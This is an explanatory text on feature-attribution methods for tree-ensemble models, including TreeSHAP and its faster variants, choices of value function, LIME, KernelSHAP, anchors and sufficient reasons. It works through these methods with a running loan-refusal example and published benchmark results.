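Analysts usually estimate a prediction gap by sampling, which means making many random copies of the row and averaging the results. Gajewski and colleagues show that for trees the squared gap has an exact formula, because the output is a sum of leaf values. With *y*ᵤ for the value of leaf *u* and *c* for the original prediction, the squared gap expands to:

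PG² = *c*² − 2*c* Σᵤ *y*ᵤ P(*u*) + Σᵤ Σᵥ *y*ᵤ *y*ᵥ P(*u* and *v*)

Here P(*u*) is the probability that the disturbed row reaches leaf *u*, and P(*u* and *v*) is the probability that it reaches both. With an absolute value instead of the square, the sum would not separate into pairs, and the calculation would need the joint behaviour of all the trees.

A row reaches a leaf when each feature on the path falls within an interval, and it reaches both of two leaves when each feature falls within the overlap of their intervals. Since the changes are independent, the probability of either event is a product with one factor per feature. An unchanged feature contributes 1 if its value lies in the interval and 0 otherwise.

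In the loan example, only three leaves have nonzero values: tree A's leaf at 1.0 and tree B's leaves at 0.2 and −0.2. When income is redrawn, the row reaches each of them with probability 0.5, and it reaches tree A's leaf only together with tree B's 0.2 leaf. The average new score is 0.5. The average squared score is 0.5 + 0.02 + 0.02 from the single leaves, plus 2 × 1.0 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 from the pair, or 0.74. The gap is therefore 1.44 − 2 × 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.74 = 0.98, as before.

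The running time grows with the square of the number of nodes. The algorithm updates each product as it moves down the trees, and each pair of nodes takes constant time because one more split changes only one factor. The changes can follow any distribution, provided they are independent and the algorithm can look up the probability of each interval. When features are correlated, independent changes, like free shuffling, can produce rows that could not occur.

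### How it compares with sampling

Gajewski and colleagues tested the formula on three datasets, covering red wine quality, California house prices and Parkinson's disease symptoms. They trained XGBoost models with either one tree or up to 40, each at most four levels deep, and perturbed the features with Gaussian noise of three sizes. They then ran sampling for about as long as the exact algorithm took and compared the results on 20,000 random pairs of a row and a feature set.

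Ordinary sampling had an error of 6 to 16 percent for the single trees and 0.8 to 1.9 percent for the larger models, where the exact algorithm took longer and so left time for thousands more samples. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its points more evenly than random sampling, reduced the error for the larger models to between 0.1 and 0.4 percent.

An error that small rarely matters when ranking features, and the exact method's advantage shrinks as models grow. Sampling time rises in proportion to the number of nodes, while the exact method's time rises with its square. The 40-tree models had at most 640 leaves. A LightGBM model with default settings has up to 3,100, or nearly 10 million pairs of leaves. A greedy ranking of 20 features repeats the calculation over these pairs 210 times, for a total of about 2 billion pairs per applicant.

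### How it compares with SHAP

Gajewski and colleagues then compared the greedy ranking with one that orders features by the absolute Shapley values SHAP computes. The two rankings differed a great deal. In the 40-tree models, the same feature came first in both rankings for 13 to 57 percent of rows, depending on the dataset and the size of the noise.

The greedy ranking nearly always scored higher than SHAP on PGI². For the Parkinson's model with medium noise, it scored 11.9 and SHAP scored 6.3. SHAP scored higher only when the noise used to build the greedy ranking differed tenfold in size from the noise used to score it. This is weak evidence for the greedy ranking, because the greedy method is built to maximise PG² at every step and PGI² is the average of PG². A method that optimises something else will usually score lower on this test, however well it describes the model.

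Gajewski and colleagues therefore ran two other tests. Both remove a ranking's top features and measure how much the prediction error rises, so a higher error means a better ranking. The first replaces the removed features with random values from the test data and averages 100 predictions. The second trains a new model without them. The table gives the error after removing the top feature in the 40-tree models, with the greedy ranking built on medium noise.

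| Dataset | Random values: SHAP | Random values: greedy | Retrained: SHAP | Retrained: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 0.944 | 0.923 | 0.670 | 0.637 |
| Californian housing | 132,000 | 137,900 | 80,920 | 72,060 |
| Parkinson's | 8.87 | 8.99 | 7.22 | 6.86 |

Gajewski and colleagues found that with random values, the greedy ranking did better on housing, and the two methods did not differ significantly on the other two datasets. With retraining, SHAP did better on all three datasets, and it usually still did better when they removed the top two or three features.

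The retraining result does not mean that SHAP describes the model more faithfully. A retrained model can make up for a missing feature with others that carry the same information, so the test partly measures what is in the data. The version of SHAP that Gajewski and colleagues used relies on the number of training rows in each node, so it also reflects relationships in the data, which may have helped it. They conclude that the two rankings perform about equally well, which fits their results.

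### When one step at a time is not enough

A greedy method can go wrong when features matter only together. The standard example is exclusive or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two yes/no features is true and 0 otherwise. *Random forest interpretation* (Saabas, 2016) uses it to show the limits of a linear breakdown. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 once either feature is known. Splitting on either feature first therefore gives no gain, so chance variation in the data determines which one a tree splits on first, if it splits at all. For a row with output 1, the path contribution is 0 for the feature split on first and 0.5 for the other.

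The original Break Down search has the same problem. It would place any third feature with a slight effect of its own ahead of the two interacting features. iBreakDown finds this interaction because fixing the two features together moves the average by 0.5. But it checks only pairs, so it would miss a rule in which three features matter only jointly.

Saabas's remedy for path contributions credits each change to the whole set of features met so far on the path. For the refused applicant, this gives 0.3 to missed payments, 0.5 to missed payments and income together, and 0.2 to income. This shows the interaction, but its size still depends on the order of the splits. With tree A reversed, the joint share is 0.6, income alone gets 0.4, and missed payments alone gets nothing.

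Ranking by the prediction gap works well on exclusive or because it starts from the full row. Redrawing either feature flips the output half the time, so both get a PG² of 0.5. The ranking fails when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a lender's model adds 1.0 to the score if at least one of two credit bureaus reports missed payments, and 0.1 if the applicant rents. Each bureau reports missed payments for 40 percent of applicants, and half of applicants rent. The applicant being explained rents and has missed payments on both records.

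Redrawing one bureau's record changes nothing, because the other still triggers the rule. Renting has a PG² of 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, so the greedy ranking puts it first. Redrawing both records clears both 36 percent of the time and has a PG² of 0.36, but the greedy search never tries that pair without renting. The greedy ranking has a PGI² of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for the ranking that puts the two bureaus first.

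Gajewski and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy method guarantees the best choice only for the top feature. Checking every possible order of the features is infeasible for most tables, but the averaged score depends only on which features are in each top group, so searching over groups is enough. The eight housing features form only 255 groups, few enough to score them all and find the best ranking for a row, but 20 features form over a million.

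## Shapley values and the TreeSHAP algorithm

Path contributions and Break Down each use a single order of the features, so the refused applicant's explanation depends on that order. If missed payments comes first, missed payments gets 0.3 and income gets 0.7. If income comes first, income gets 0.4 and missed payments gets 0.6. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Here there are only two, so missed payments gets 0.45 and income gets 0.55.

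The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among members who contribute unequally. For a prediction, the features are the members and the score is the earnings. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, popularised this use from 2017. With *M* features, the contribution of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] · [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)], over all sets *S* of features without *i*

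The value function *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With three features, a given feature comes first in a third of the orderings, last in a third, and second after a particular other feature in a sixth.

### Why this average

Shapley proved that only one rule for assigning credit has all four of the following properties. The contributions sum to the total, which makes the attribution additive. Two features that always change the value by the same amount get equal credit. A feature that never changes the value gets nothing. If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two.

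In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) emphasize consistency. An attribution method is consistent if it never lowers a feature's contribution when the model changes so that revealing the feature raises the prediction at least as much as before, whichever other features are already known. Shapley values are consistent because each one is an average of the feature's effects on the prediction, with fixed weights, and an average can't fall if none of its terms does.

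Path contributions lack this property. In the fever-and-cough example, the original tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and the four combinations are equally common. The changed tree adds 10 for every patient with a cough and splits on cough first instead of fever. For a patient with both symptoms, the path contribution of cough falls from 40 to 25, even though cough now adds more to the prediction. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

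Averaging also fixes two failures of the greedy methods. For exclusive or, path contributions give 0 to one feature and 0.5 to the other, while Shapley values give 0.25 to each. In the model with two interchangeable credit bureaus, each bureau gets 0.18 and renting, the trivial feature, gets 0.05, so renting no longer ranks first.

### Adding up the trees

The last of Shapley's four properties makes the method practical for boosted models. Because the raw score is a sum over trees, we can compute Shapley values for each tree and add them to get the Shapley values of the whole model. For the refused applicant, tree A contributes 0.45 for missed payments and 0.35 for income, and tree B contributes 0.2 for income alone. The totals are 0.45 for missed payments and 0.55 for income, as before.

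Working tree by tree also saves time. Under the value functions that tree software uses, a feature has a Shapley value of zero in any tree that doesn't split on it, so the calculation for each tree involves only the features it splits on.

### What the model predicts when a feature is unknown

A tree can't make a prediction with a feature missing, so the value function *v* has to supply a value for it. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the choice of value function is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. Shapley's proof doesn't help with this choice, because his rule is unique only once *v* is fixed. Three kinds of value function are common.

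- **Interventional** (or marginal): the unknown features take their values from a table of background rows, and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction over those rows. This is what Break Down does.
- **Conditional** (or observational): *v*(*S*) is the average prediction for rows that match the applicant on the known features, so correlations count.
- **Path-dependent**: the row moves down each tree as usual when it meets a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature it follows both branches, and the method weights the results by cover.

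In the loan example all three agree, because missed payments and income are independent. Suppose instead that missed payments and low income tend to occur together. Of the 100 applicants, 30 have both, 10 have only missed payments, 20 have only a low income, and 40 have neither. The model is the same, but the average score is now 0.3, which leaves 0.9 to divide among the features for the refused applicant.

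| Value function | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| Path-dependent, tree A as drawn | 0.525 | 0.375 |
| Path-dependent, tree A reversed | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Interventional and conditional Shapley values treat correlation differently. If only the missed payments are known, the interventional kind still uses a 50 percent chance of a low income, which gives a prediction of 0.5. The conditional kind uses the 75 percent rate among applicants with missed payments, which gives 0.85.

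The path-dependent kind mixes the two. Tree A splits on missed payments first. When only that feature is known, the covers below the split reflect the correlation, because they count only applicants with missed payments. When only income is known, the two branches at the root are weighted 40 to 60 whatever the applicant's income, so the weights don't reflect the correlation. If the tree splits on income first instead, the two features swap roles, and the main reason for the refusal changes although every score stays the same.

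Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, then at the lender Discover, described the same problem in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). They constructed two trees that compute the same function of two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, but split on them in opposite orders. The trees score almost equally on the measures that training algorithms use to choose splits, so training could plausibly produce either. For 27 percent of rows, the two trees' path-dependent values rank the features in opposite orders. In their numerical example, one tree gives *x*₁ about −0.49 and *x*₂ −0.25, and the other gives them −0.29 and −0.45. The interventional values are −0.40 and −0.35 for both trees.

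Filom and colleagues show that as the training set grows, path-dependent values generally approach neither the interventional nor the conditional values. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, give another pair of equivalent trees, in which a feature's path-dependent value is positive for one tree and negative for the other.

### True to the model or true to the data

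Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function and used the interventional one as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is the right definition. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between income and missed payments in the world, so one should measure an input's effect by setting its value while leaving the distribution of the other inputs unchanged. Conditioning measures what one would infer from observing the input, which includes the effects of anything correlated with it.

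Their example is a model that outputs its first feature and ignores its second, on data where the two binary features always agree. For a row where both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The conditional value function gives each feature 0.25, although the model never uses the second. The interventional value function gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 0.

Like unrestricted shuffling, interventional SHAP evaluates the model on rows that could not occur. Its defenders accept this because the model computes an output for such rows.

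Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional and conditional Shapley values suit different purposes. To test which better explains the model itself, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average applicant's value. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

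That result was nearly guaranteed, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to the average. The test still shows that conditional values can direct applicants to features the model hardly uses.

To test explanations of the data rather than the model, Chen and colleagues took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by interventional values, because the conditional values gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes to test,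 who cares about the disease and not about that particular regression. Another remedy, which Chen and colleagues also tried, is to fit an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so that even interventional values spread the credit.

Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional Shapley values to detect bias. In a mortality model trained without body mass index, the index still received credit under this method because it correlates with waist circumference and other features the model used. An auditor could look for a protected characteristic in the same way, though Chen and colleagues note that checking the correlations would also work.

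*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) offers another option, which uses knowledge of how the features causally affect one another. If losing income causes people to miss payments, income gets credit for that indirect effect as well as its direct one, and the method reports the two separately. This requires a causal diagram, which a lender may not have.

Interventional Shapley values are better for the refused applicant, because the question is what the lender's model did with the application. The conditional value of 0.475 for missed payments includes credit for predicting a low income, which the model already had as an input. Path-dependent values are harder to defend for either purpose, since two models that always make the same predictions can get different explanations. They are popular because they are fast to compute and need no background data.

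### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every subset

The Shapley formula covers every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for path-dependent Shapley values, computes the same sum without listing every subset.

The first is that a leaf's part in *v*(*S*) is a product with one factor for each feature on the path to it. If the feature is known, the factor is 1 when the row passes all the path's tests on that feature and 0 when it fails one. Call this *o*. If the feature is unknown, the factor is the share of cover that goes the leaf's way at those tests. Call this *z*. For a leaf with value *y*:

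leaf's part of *v*(*S*) = *y* · (product of *o*ⱼ for *j* in *S*) · (product of *z*ⱼ for *j* on the path but not in *S*)

In the original loan example, only one leaf of tree A has a nonzero value. For that leaf, *z* is 0.4 for missed payments and 0.5 for income, and *o* is 1 for both features for the refused applicant. The leaf's weight is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only missed payments is known, 0.4 when only income is known, and 1.0 when both are known.

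The second fact is that a subset's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size. The algorithm can therefore merge all subsets of the same size into one running total. It does this by multiplying out a polynomial with one factor, *z* + *oy*, for each feature, where *y* now just marks how many features are known. For tree A's leaf:

(0.4 + *y*)(0.5 + *y*) = 0.2 + 0.9*y* + *y*²

The 0.9 is the total for the two subsets of size one. To find the credit for missed payments, the algorithm removes that feature's factor, which leaves 0.5 + *y*. With two features on the path, sizes zero and one each have a weight of ½, so the weighted sum is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Multiplying by *o* − *z* = 0.6 gives 0.45. The same steps for income give 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and both results match tree A's earlier contributions.

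TreeSHAP updates the totals as it moves down a tree, so it does the calculations for the upper part of a path only once for all the leaves that share it. If a path splits on the same feature twice, it removes the old factor and inserts a combined one.

For a model with *M* features and *T* trees, each with at most *L* leaves and depth *D*, TreeSHAP reduces the time per row from order *TL*·2^*M* to order *TLD*². Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from an XGBoost model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds. Depth matters more for LightGBM, whose 31-leaf trees can be 5 to 30 levels deep, so *D*² can range from 25 to 900.

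The SHAP package has another version of TreeSHAP for interventional Shapley values. It compares the row being explained with each background row, so its running time grows with the number of background rows. Filom and colleagues report that SHAP's documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, found that for some models the package kept only the first 100 rows supplied, without warning. With 100 random rows, an estimated proportion of 20 percent has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

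CatBoost's trees use the same split at every node of a level, so a row's interventional Shapley values from a tree depend only on the leaf it reaches. Filom and colleagues compute the values for every leaf in advance, using the covers from the whole training set, and then look them up.

### Faster algorithms, 2022 to 2026

Linear TreeSHAP (2022) stores each polynomial as its values at several fixed points instead of as a list of coefficients. Adding a feature then takes one multiplication per point, and the time per leaf grows with the tree depth *D* instead of *D*². Recovering a weighted sum of the coefficients at the end magnifies rounding errors. FastTreeSHAP, from the same year, has a version whose time per leaf also grows with *D*, but only after a preparatory step that takes twice as long with each extra level of depth.

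The interventional kind was much slower to compute until recently. Nadel and Wettenstein start with a single background row. If the background applicant has neither missed payments nor a low income, the refused applicant reaches tree A's 1.0 leaf only when both features keep their own values, so each gets 0.5. If the background applicant has only missed payments, income gets the full 1.0, and if they have only a low income, missed payments gets it. The 20 background applicants with both features contribute nothing. The averages over all 100 are (30 × 0.5 + 30)/100 = 0.45 for missed payments and (30 × 0.5 + 20)/100 = 0.35 for income.

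Many background rows have the same results at the splits on a path, so the applicant doesn't need to be compared with each row separately. The Woodelf algorithm counts how many background rows share each pattern of results at each leaf and calculates the credit once per pattern. Its running time therefore grows with the number of background rows plus the number of rows to explain, instead of with their product. An earlier method, PLTreeSHAP, scales the same way but is slower.

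Nadel and Wettenstein timed the methods on a network-intrusion dataset with about 3 million rows to explain, 4.9 million background rows and 127 features. The model was an XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees of depth six. They estimated the times marked with an asterisk instead of running those methods to completion.

| Method | Path-dependent | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP package | 51 minutes | 8 years* |
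| Best earlier method on a CPU | 373 seconds | 44 minutes |
| GPUTreeSHAP | 7.9 seconds | 3 months* |
| Woodelf on a CPU | 96 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Woodelf on a GPU | 3.3 seconds | 16 seconds |

Woodelf works best on shallow trees because the number of pattern pairs it handles triples with each level, from 729 at depth six to about 3.5 billion at depth 20. A LightGBM tree without a depth limit can grow that deep.

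The latest change in widely used software concerns the path-dependent kind. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, replace the sum over subset sizes with an integral. Imagine that each feature is revealed at a random moment between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. If feature *i* appears at time *t*, each of the others is already known with probability *t*, so its average factor is (1 − *t*)*z* + *to*. A leaf's credit to feature *i* is then:

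*y* · (*o*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ) · ∫ ∏ [(1 − *t*)*z*ⱼ + *to*ⱼ] d*t*, from *t* = 0 to 1, with one factor for each other feature *j* on the path

Here *y* is again the leaf's value. In tree A, the only other factor for missed payments is income's, 0.5 + 0.5*t*, which averages 0.75. Multiplying that average by 0.6 gives 0.45, as before.

The integrand is a polynomial in *t*, so Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical method, can integrate it exactly from its values at a few well-chosen points. Eight points give an exact result for any path with up to 16 different features. Wettenstein and colleagues found that on longer paths, the error with eight points was no larger than ordinary rounding error. Using the same eight points everywhere also lets a processor do several calculations at once.

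On a CPU, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.6 times faster than XGBoost's existing TreeSHAP across 12 models, with a median of 3.8. For an image-classification model of 10,000 trees, the time to explain 1,000 rows fell from 51.8 to 5.6 seconds. The new method was also more accurate on deep trees. Beyond a depth of 32, its contributions still added up to the model's score, but the old algorithm's did not.

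XGBoost adopted the method in version 3.3.0, according to its release notes of 17 June 2026. In *QuadraSHAP* (September 2026), Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues apply the same integral to other models built from products, including survival models, and give a bound on the error before the calculation starts. Path-dependent values are now faster to compute and more precise, but they mean the same thing as before and still depend on how the trees happen to be arranged.

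### What LightGBM returns

LightGBM computes Shapley values when the user sets pred_contrib=True in Python or type="contrib" in R. The R documentation page *Predicted values based on class lgb.Booster* describes the output as a matrix with one row per case, one column per feature, and a final column for the baseline. The refused applicant's row would be 0.45, 0.55 and 0.2, which sum to the raw score of 1.2. Anyone who plots or ranks the columns has to drop the baseline column first, or it will look like a feature. For a model with several classes, the matrix holds one such block per class, side by side, so two features and three classes need nine columns.

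The values are in raw-score units. In a yes-or-no model trained with the usual loss, these are log-odds, so the same contribution can change the probability by different amounts. Adding 0.45 for missed payments directly to the baseline moves the score from 0.2 to 0.65 and the probability from 55 to 66 percent. If income's 0.55 is added first, the same 0.45 moves the score from 0.75 to 1.2 and the probability from 68 to 77 percent. A report that calls the contribution "0.45 points of default risk" would therefore be wrong.

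LightGBM uses the path-dependent value function, so the order of splits in its trees affects the result whenever features are correlated. The SHAP package can compute interventional values from the model and a background table. LightGBM does not offer pred_contrib for linear trees, whose leaves each hold a small linear regression, because TreeSHAP assumes a fixed value in each leaf.

### Summary plots and interaction values

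A summary plot shows the Shapley values of a whole dataset. Each feature has its own row of dots, with one dot per case. A dot's horizontal position is the feature's Shapley value for that case, and its colour shows whether the feature's own value is high or low. The features usually appear in order of their mean absolute Shapley value. For the original loan example, the plot would contain these values:

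| Applicants | Number | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, low income | 20 | +0.45 | +0.55 |
| Missed payments, high income | 20 | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| No missed payments, low income | 30 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| No missed payments, high income | 30 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

The mean absolute value is 0.40 for income and 0.24 for missed payments, so income comes first. The dots also show that low incomes raise the score and high incomes lower it, which a bar chart of the two averages would leave out.

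For applicants with a high income and missed payments, the missed-payments feature has a Shapley value of +0.15, even though their score would be the same without the missed payments. The +0.15 comes from the ordering that reveals missed payments before income, when a low income is still possible. A Shapley value measures how much revealing a feature moves the expected score, averaged over orderings, which can differ from how much the score would change if the feature itself changed.

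A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. The SHAP tutorial *Census income classification with LightGBM* explains that vertical spread at a single feature value comes from interactions. In the loan example, applicants with missed payments have dots at 0.45 and 0.15, depending on their income. In a model with one split per tree, all the dots for a given feature value fall at the same height.

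SHAP interaction values measure this spread for a single prediction. Lundberg and colleagues measure the interaction of a pair as iBreakDown does, average it over the sets of other features that could already be known, and give half to each feature of the pair. For the refused applicant, the interaction is again 0.3. Each feature gets 0.15 of it, which leaves main effects of 0.30 and 0.40:

| | Missed payments | Income |
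|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Each row sums to the feature's Shapley value, and the whole table sums to 1.0. With more features, an effect that needs three of them together is spread over the pairs, so the table can't show that all three were needed.

Lundberg and colleagues compute the table by running TreeSHAP twice for each feature, once with the feature always known and once with it always unknown. This multiplies the running time by the number of features. The quadrature method helps more here than with ordinary Shapley values. In tests by Wettenstein and colleagues, it computed pairwise interactions 3.8 to 58 times faster than the old algorithm on a CPU, but on a GPU it was slower for three of the 11 models they could compare.

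## Local surrogates, rules and counterfactuals

Path contributions and TreeSHAP use the node values and covers stored in the trees. Other methods only need to run the model on chosen rows, so they work on any kind of model. Some can also be used to find, for example, which facts guaranteed the refusal or what would have to change for the lender to accept.

### LIME: a linear model fitted around one case

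LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear model to the large model's predictions around one row and presents the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. The linear model is a local surrogate, a readable stand-in that only has to match the large model near that row.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse the default version for tables. It cuts each numerical feature at its quartiles into four bins, then makes 5,000 artificial rows. For every feature of every row, it picks a bin at random and draws a value from within it. The large model scores all these rows. LIME then replaces each value with 1 if it falls in the same bin as the applicant's value and 0 if it doesn't, and fits a linear regression from these ones and zeros to the scores.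 A row that differs from the applicant in the bins of *k* features gets this weight in the regression:

exp(−*k* / 2ν²)

The kernel width ν sets how quickly the weight falls. Because of the binning, the output describes ranges of values, such as "income between 18,000 and 27,000: +0.3".

The two features in the loan example are already yes/no, so LIME doesn't bin them and samples their values at the rates in the data. The table gives LIME's coefficients for the refused applicant at three kernel widths. The coefficients are on the raw scale, although LIME normally explains a classifier's probability.

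| Kernel width ν | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Very wide | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With a very wide kernel, every row counts equally, and each coefficient is a difference between two averages. Applicants with missed payments score 0.5 on average and the others score 0, so missed payments gets a coefficient of 0.50. As the kernel narrows, the coefficients approach 1.0 and 1.4, and each is the amount by which the score falls when only its feature changes. If the kernel narrows further, exact copies of the applicant carry almost all the weight, and a small penalty in LIME's regression pulls both coefficients to zero. The coefficients don't sum to 1.0, the difference between the applicant's score and the average, at any width in the table, because LIME doesn't require them to.

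Income ranks first at every width in this example, but in other cases changing the width can even change a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a smooth regression model on a wine dataset and found that one feature's coefficient was negative at some widths and positive at others. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel and think the default, which grows with the square root of the number of features, is satisfactory.

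However, a wide kernel makes the explanation less local. With ten numerical features, an artificial row shares all ten bins with the applicant about once in a million draws, so a sample of 5,000 will almost never contain one. The average row differs from the applicant in 7.5 features and still gets more than half the weight of an exact match. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) also notes that binning before sampling produces a neighbourhood that is more global than local. The sampling also treats features as independent, so it creates the same kind of impossible rows as free shuffling.

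### Seeds, bins and trees

Because the rows are drawn at random, two runs with different seeds give different coefficients, and features with similar coefficients can change order. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore report 100 runs for each explanation. They prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of rows grows. An analyst can therefore reduce this noise by drawing more rows, though narrow kernels require far more.

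Using more rows doesn't remove the effects of binning. Two applicants whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation apart from noise, even if the model scores them differently. Two applicants with nearly equal incomes on either side of a quartile can get quite different explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features for a row near the middle of the data. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins per feature, but all close to zero with five, because the middle bin's average equalled the average of the other four.

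Their analysis does support LIME in some respects. For a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's, and a feature that the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from noise.

Each leaf of a tree covers a box in feature space, and LIME can credit a feature merely because the row falls within a distant box's range for that feature. In the loan model, one such box contains applicants with both missed payments and a low income. An applicant with missed payments and a high income scores −0.2 with or without the missed payments, but LIME with a kernel width of 1 gives missed payments a coefficient of +0.38. The Shapley value has a milder version of this problem, at +0.15. Garreau and von Luxburg call such artefacts undesirable, but expect them to be less visible in tables with many features, where a row rarely falls within a box's range on most features.

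### KernelSHAP: the same regression with other weights

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression gives Shapley values if the weights are chosen for that purpose. The resulting method, KernelSHAP, doesn't bin. A 1 means that a feature keeps the applicant's value, and a 0 means that it takes its values from background rows, as in interventional SHAP. When *s* of the *M* features keep their values, the weight is:

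(*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *s*) · *s* · (*M* − *s*)]

C(*M*, *s*) is the number of sets of *s* features. If *s* is 0 or *M*, the formula divides by zero, and the method treats the weight as infinite. The linear model must then match the baseline when no feature is known and the applicant's score when all are.

For the refused applicant, the two coefficients must therefore sum to 1.0. As in Break Down, the coefficient would be 0.3 for missed payments alone and 0.4 for income alone. These add up to 0.7, and because the two cases have equal weight, the regression splits the missing 0.3 evenly. The coefficients are then 0.45 for missed payments and 0.55 for income, the same as before.

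LIME gives less weight to rows that are less like the applicant, while KernelSHAP gives the most weight to sets in which almost all or almost none of the features are known. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. Sarpong and Commey list both LIME's distribution of artificial rows and SHAP's value function among the hidden choices behind attribution methods.

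With 20 features, KernelSHAP has to sample the feature sets, so its output varies with the seed, as LIME's does. TreeSHAP makes this sampling unnecessary when the model consists only of boosted trees. KernelSHAP is still useful when the lender's final score also depends on something other than trees, such as a neural network whose output is averaged with theirs.

### Rules and anchors

Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, describe two methods that use a tree as the surrogate. TREPAN trains a single tree to imitate the large model over the whole dataset, which takes little compute but often misses complicated patterns. LORE trains a small tree on artificial rows near one case, then extracts one rule for why the case got its prediction and others for what would change it. Like LIME, LORE has to fit a new surrogate for every case.

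In 2018, LIME's creators proposed anchors, which explain a decision without fitting a surrogate. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model's decision rarely changes, whatever values the other features take. Its precision is the share that get the same decision among the rows that meet its conditions. In the loan example, "missed payments" has a precision of 50 percent, because half of those applicants have a high income and are accepted. "Low income" has a precision of 40 percent, and the two together have 100 percent. A greedy search would start with missed payments because its precision is higher, find that 50 percent is too low, and add low income.

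Like the other greedy methods, this search has trouble with features that matter only together. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, show that for some models two conditions are enough, but the greedy search returns more conditions as the number of features grows. In an exclusive or, for example, fixing either of the two relevant features alone leaves the precision at 50 percent, so neither scores higher than an irrelevant feature. If the search breaks ties at random in a table of 20 features, it returns eight conditions on average.

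Blanc and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids this. For most rows, the number of conditions it returns depends on how many conditions the model's decisions need on average, not on the number of columns. But their proof assumes that features are yes/no and that all combinations of them are equally common, which is true of few real tables.

### Exact sufficient reasons

A rule with 99 percent precision still has exceptions. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation or a prime implicant, is a set of the applicant's values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are, and dropping any value from the set would lose the guarantee. Blanc and colleagues point out that a full guarantee can require many more values. A single condition may give the same decision 99 percent of the time when the only full guarantee has to fix every feature.

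Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, compute sufficient reasons for XGBoost models with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. They turn each path in each tree into a statement such as "if missed payments and low income, then tree A outputs 1.0", and add the rule that the outputs sum to the score. They start from the applicant's full row and drop one feature at a time. After each drop, Z3 searches for a row that agrees with the remaining values but gets the opposite decision. If it finds one, the feature goes back in; otherwise it stays out.

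For the refused applicant, dropping income lets Z3 find a row with missed payments and a high income, which scores −0.2. Dropping missed payments instead lets it find a row that scores 0.2. Both features must stay, so the sufficient reason is "missed payments and low income".

If an applicant has both a clean record and a high income, either fact alone guarantees acceptance, so there are two sufficient reasons, and the procedure returns whichever it doesn't drop first. Blanc and colleagues note that a model can also have one reason with a single feature and another with all the features but one, even though neither can be shortened.

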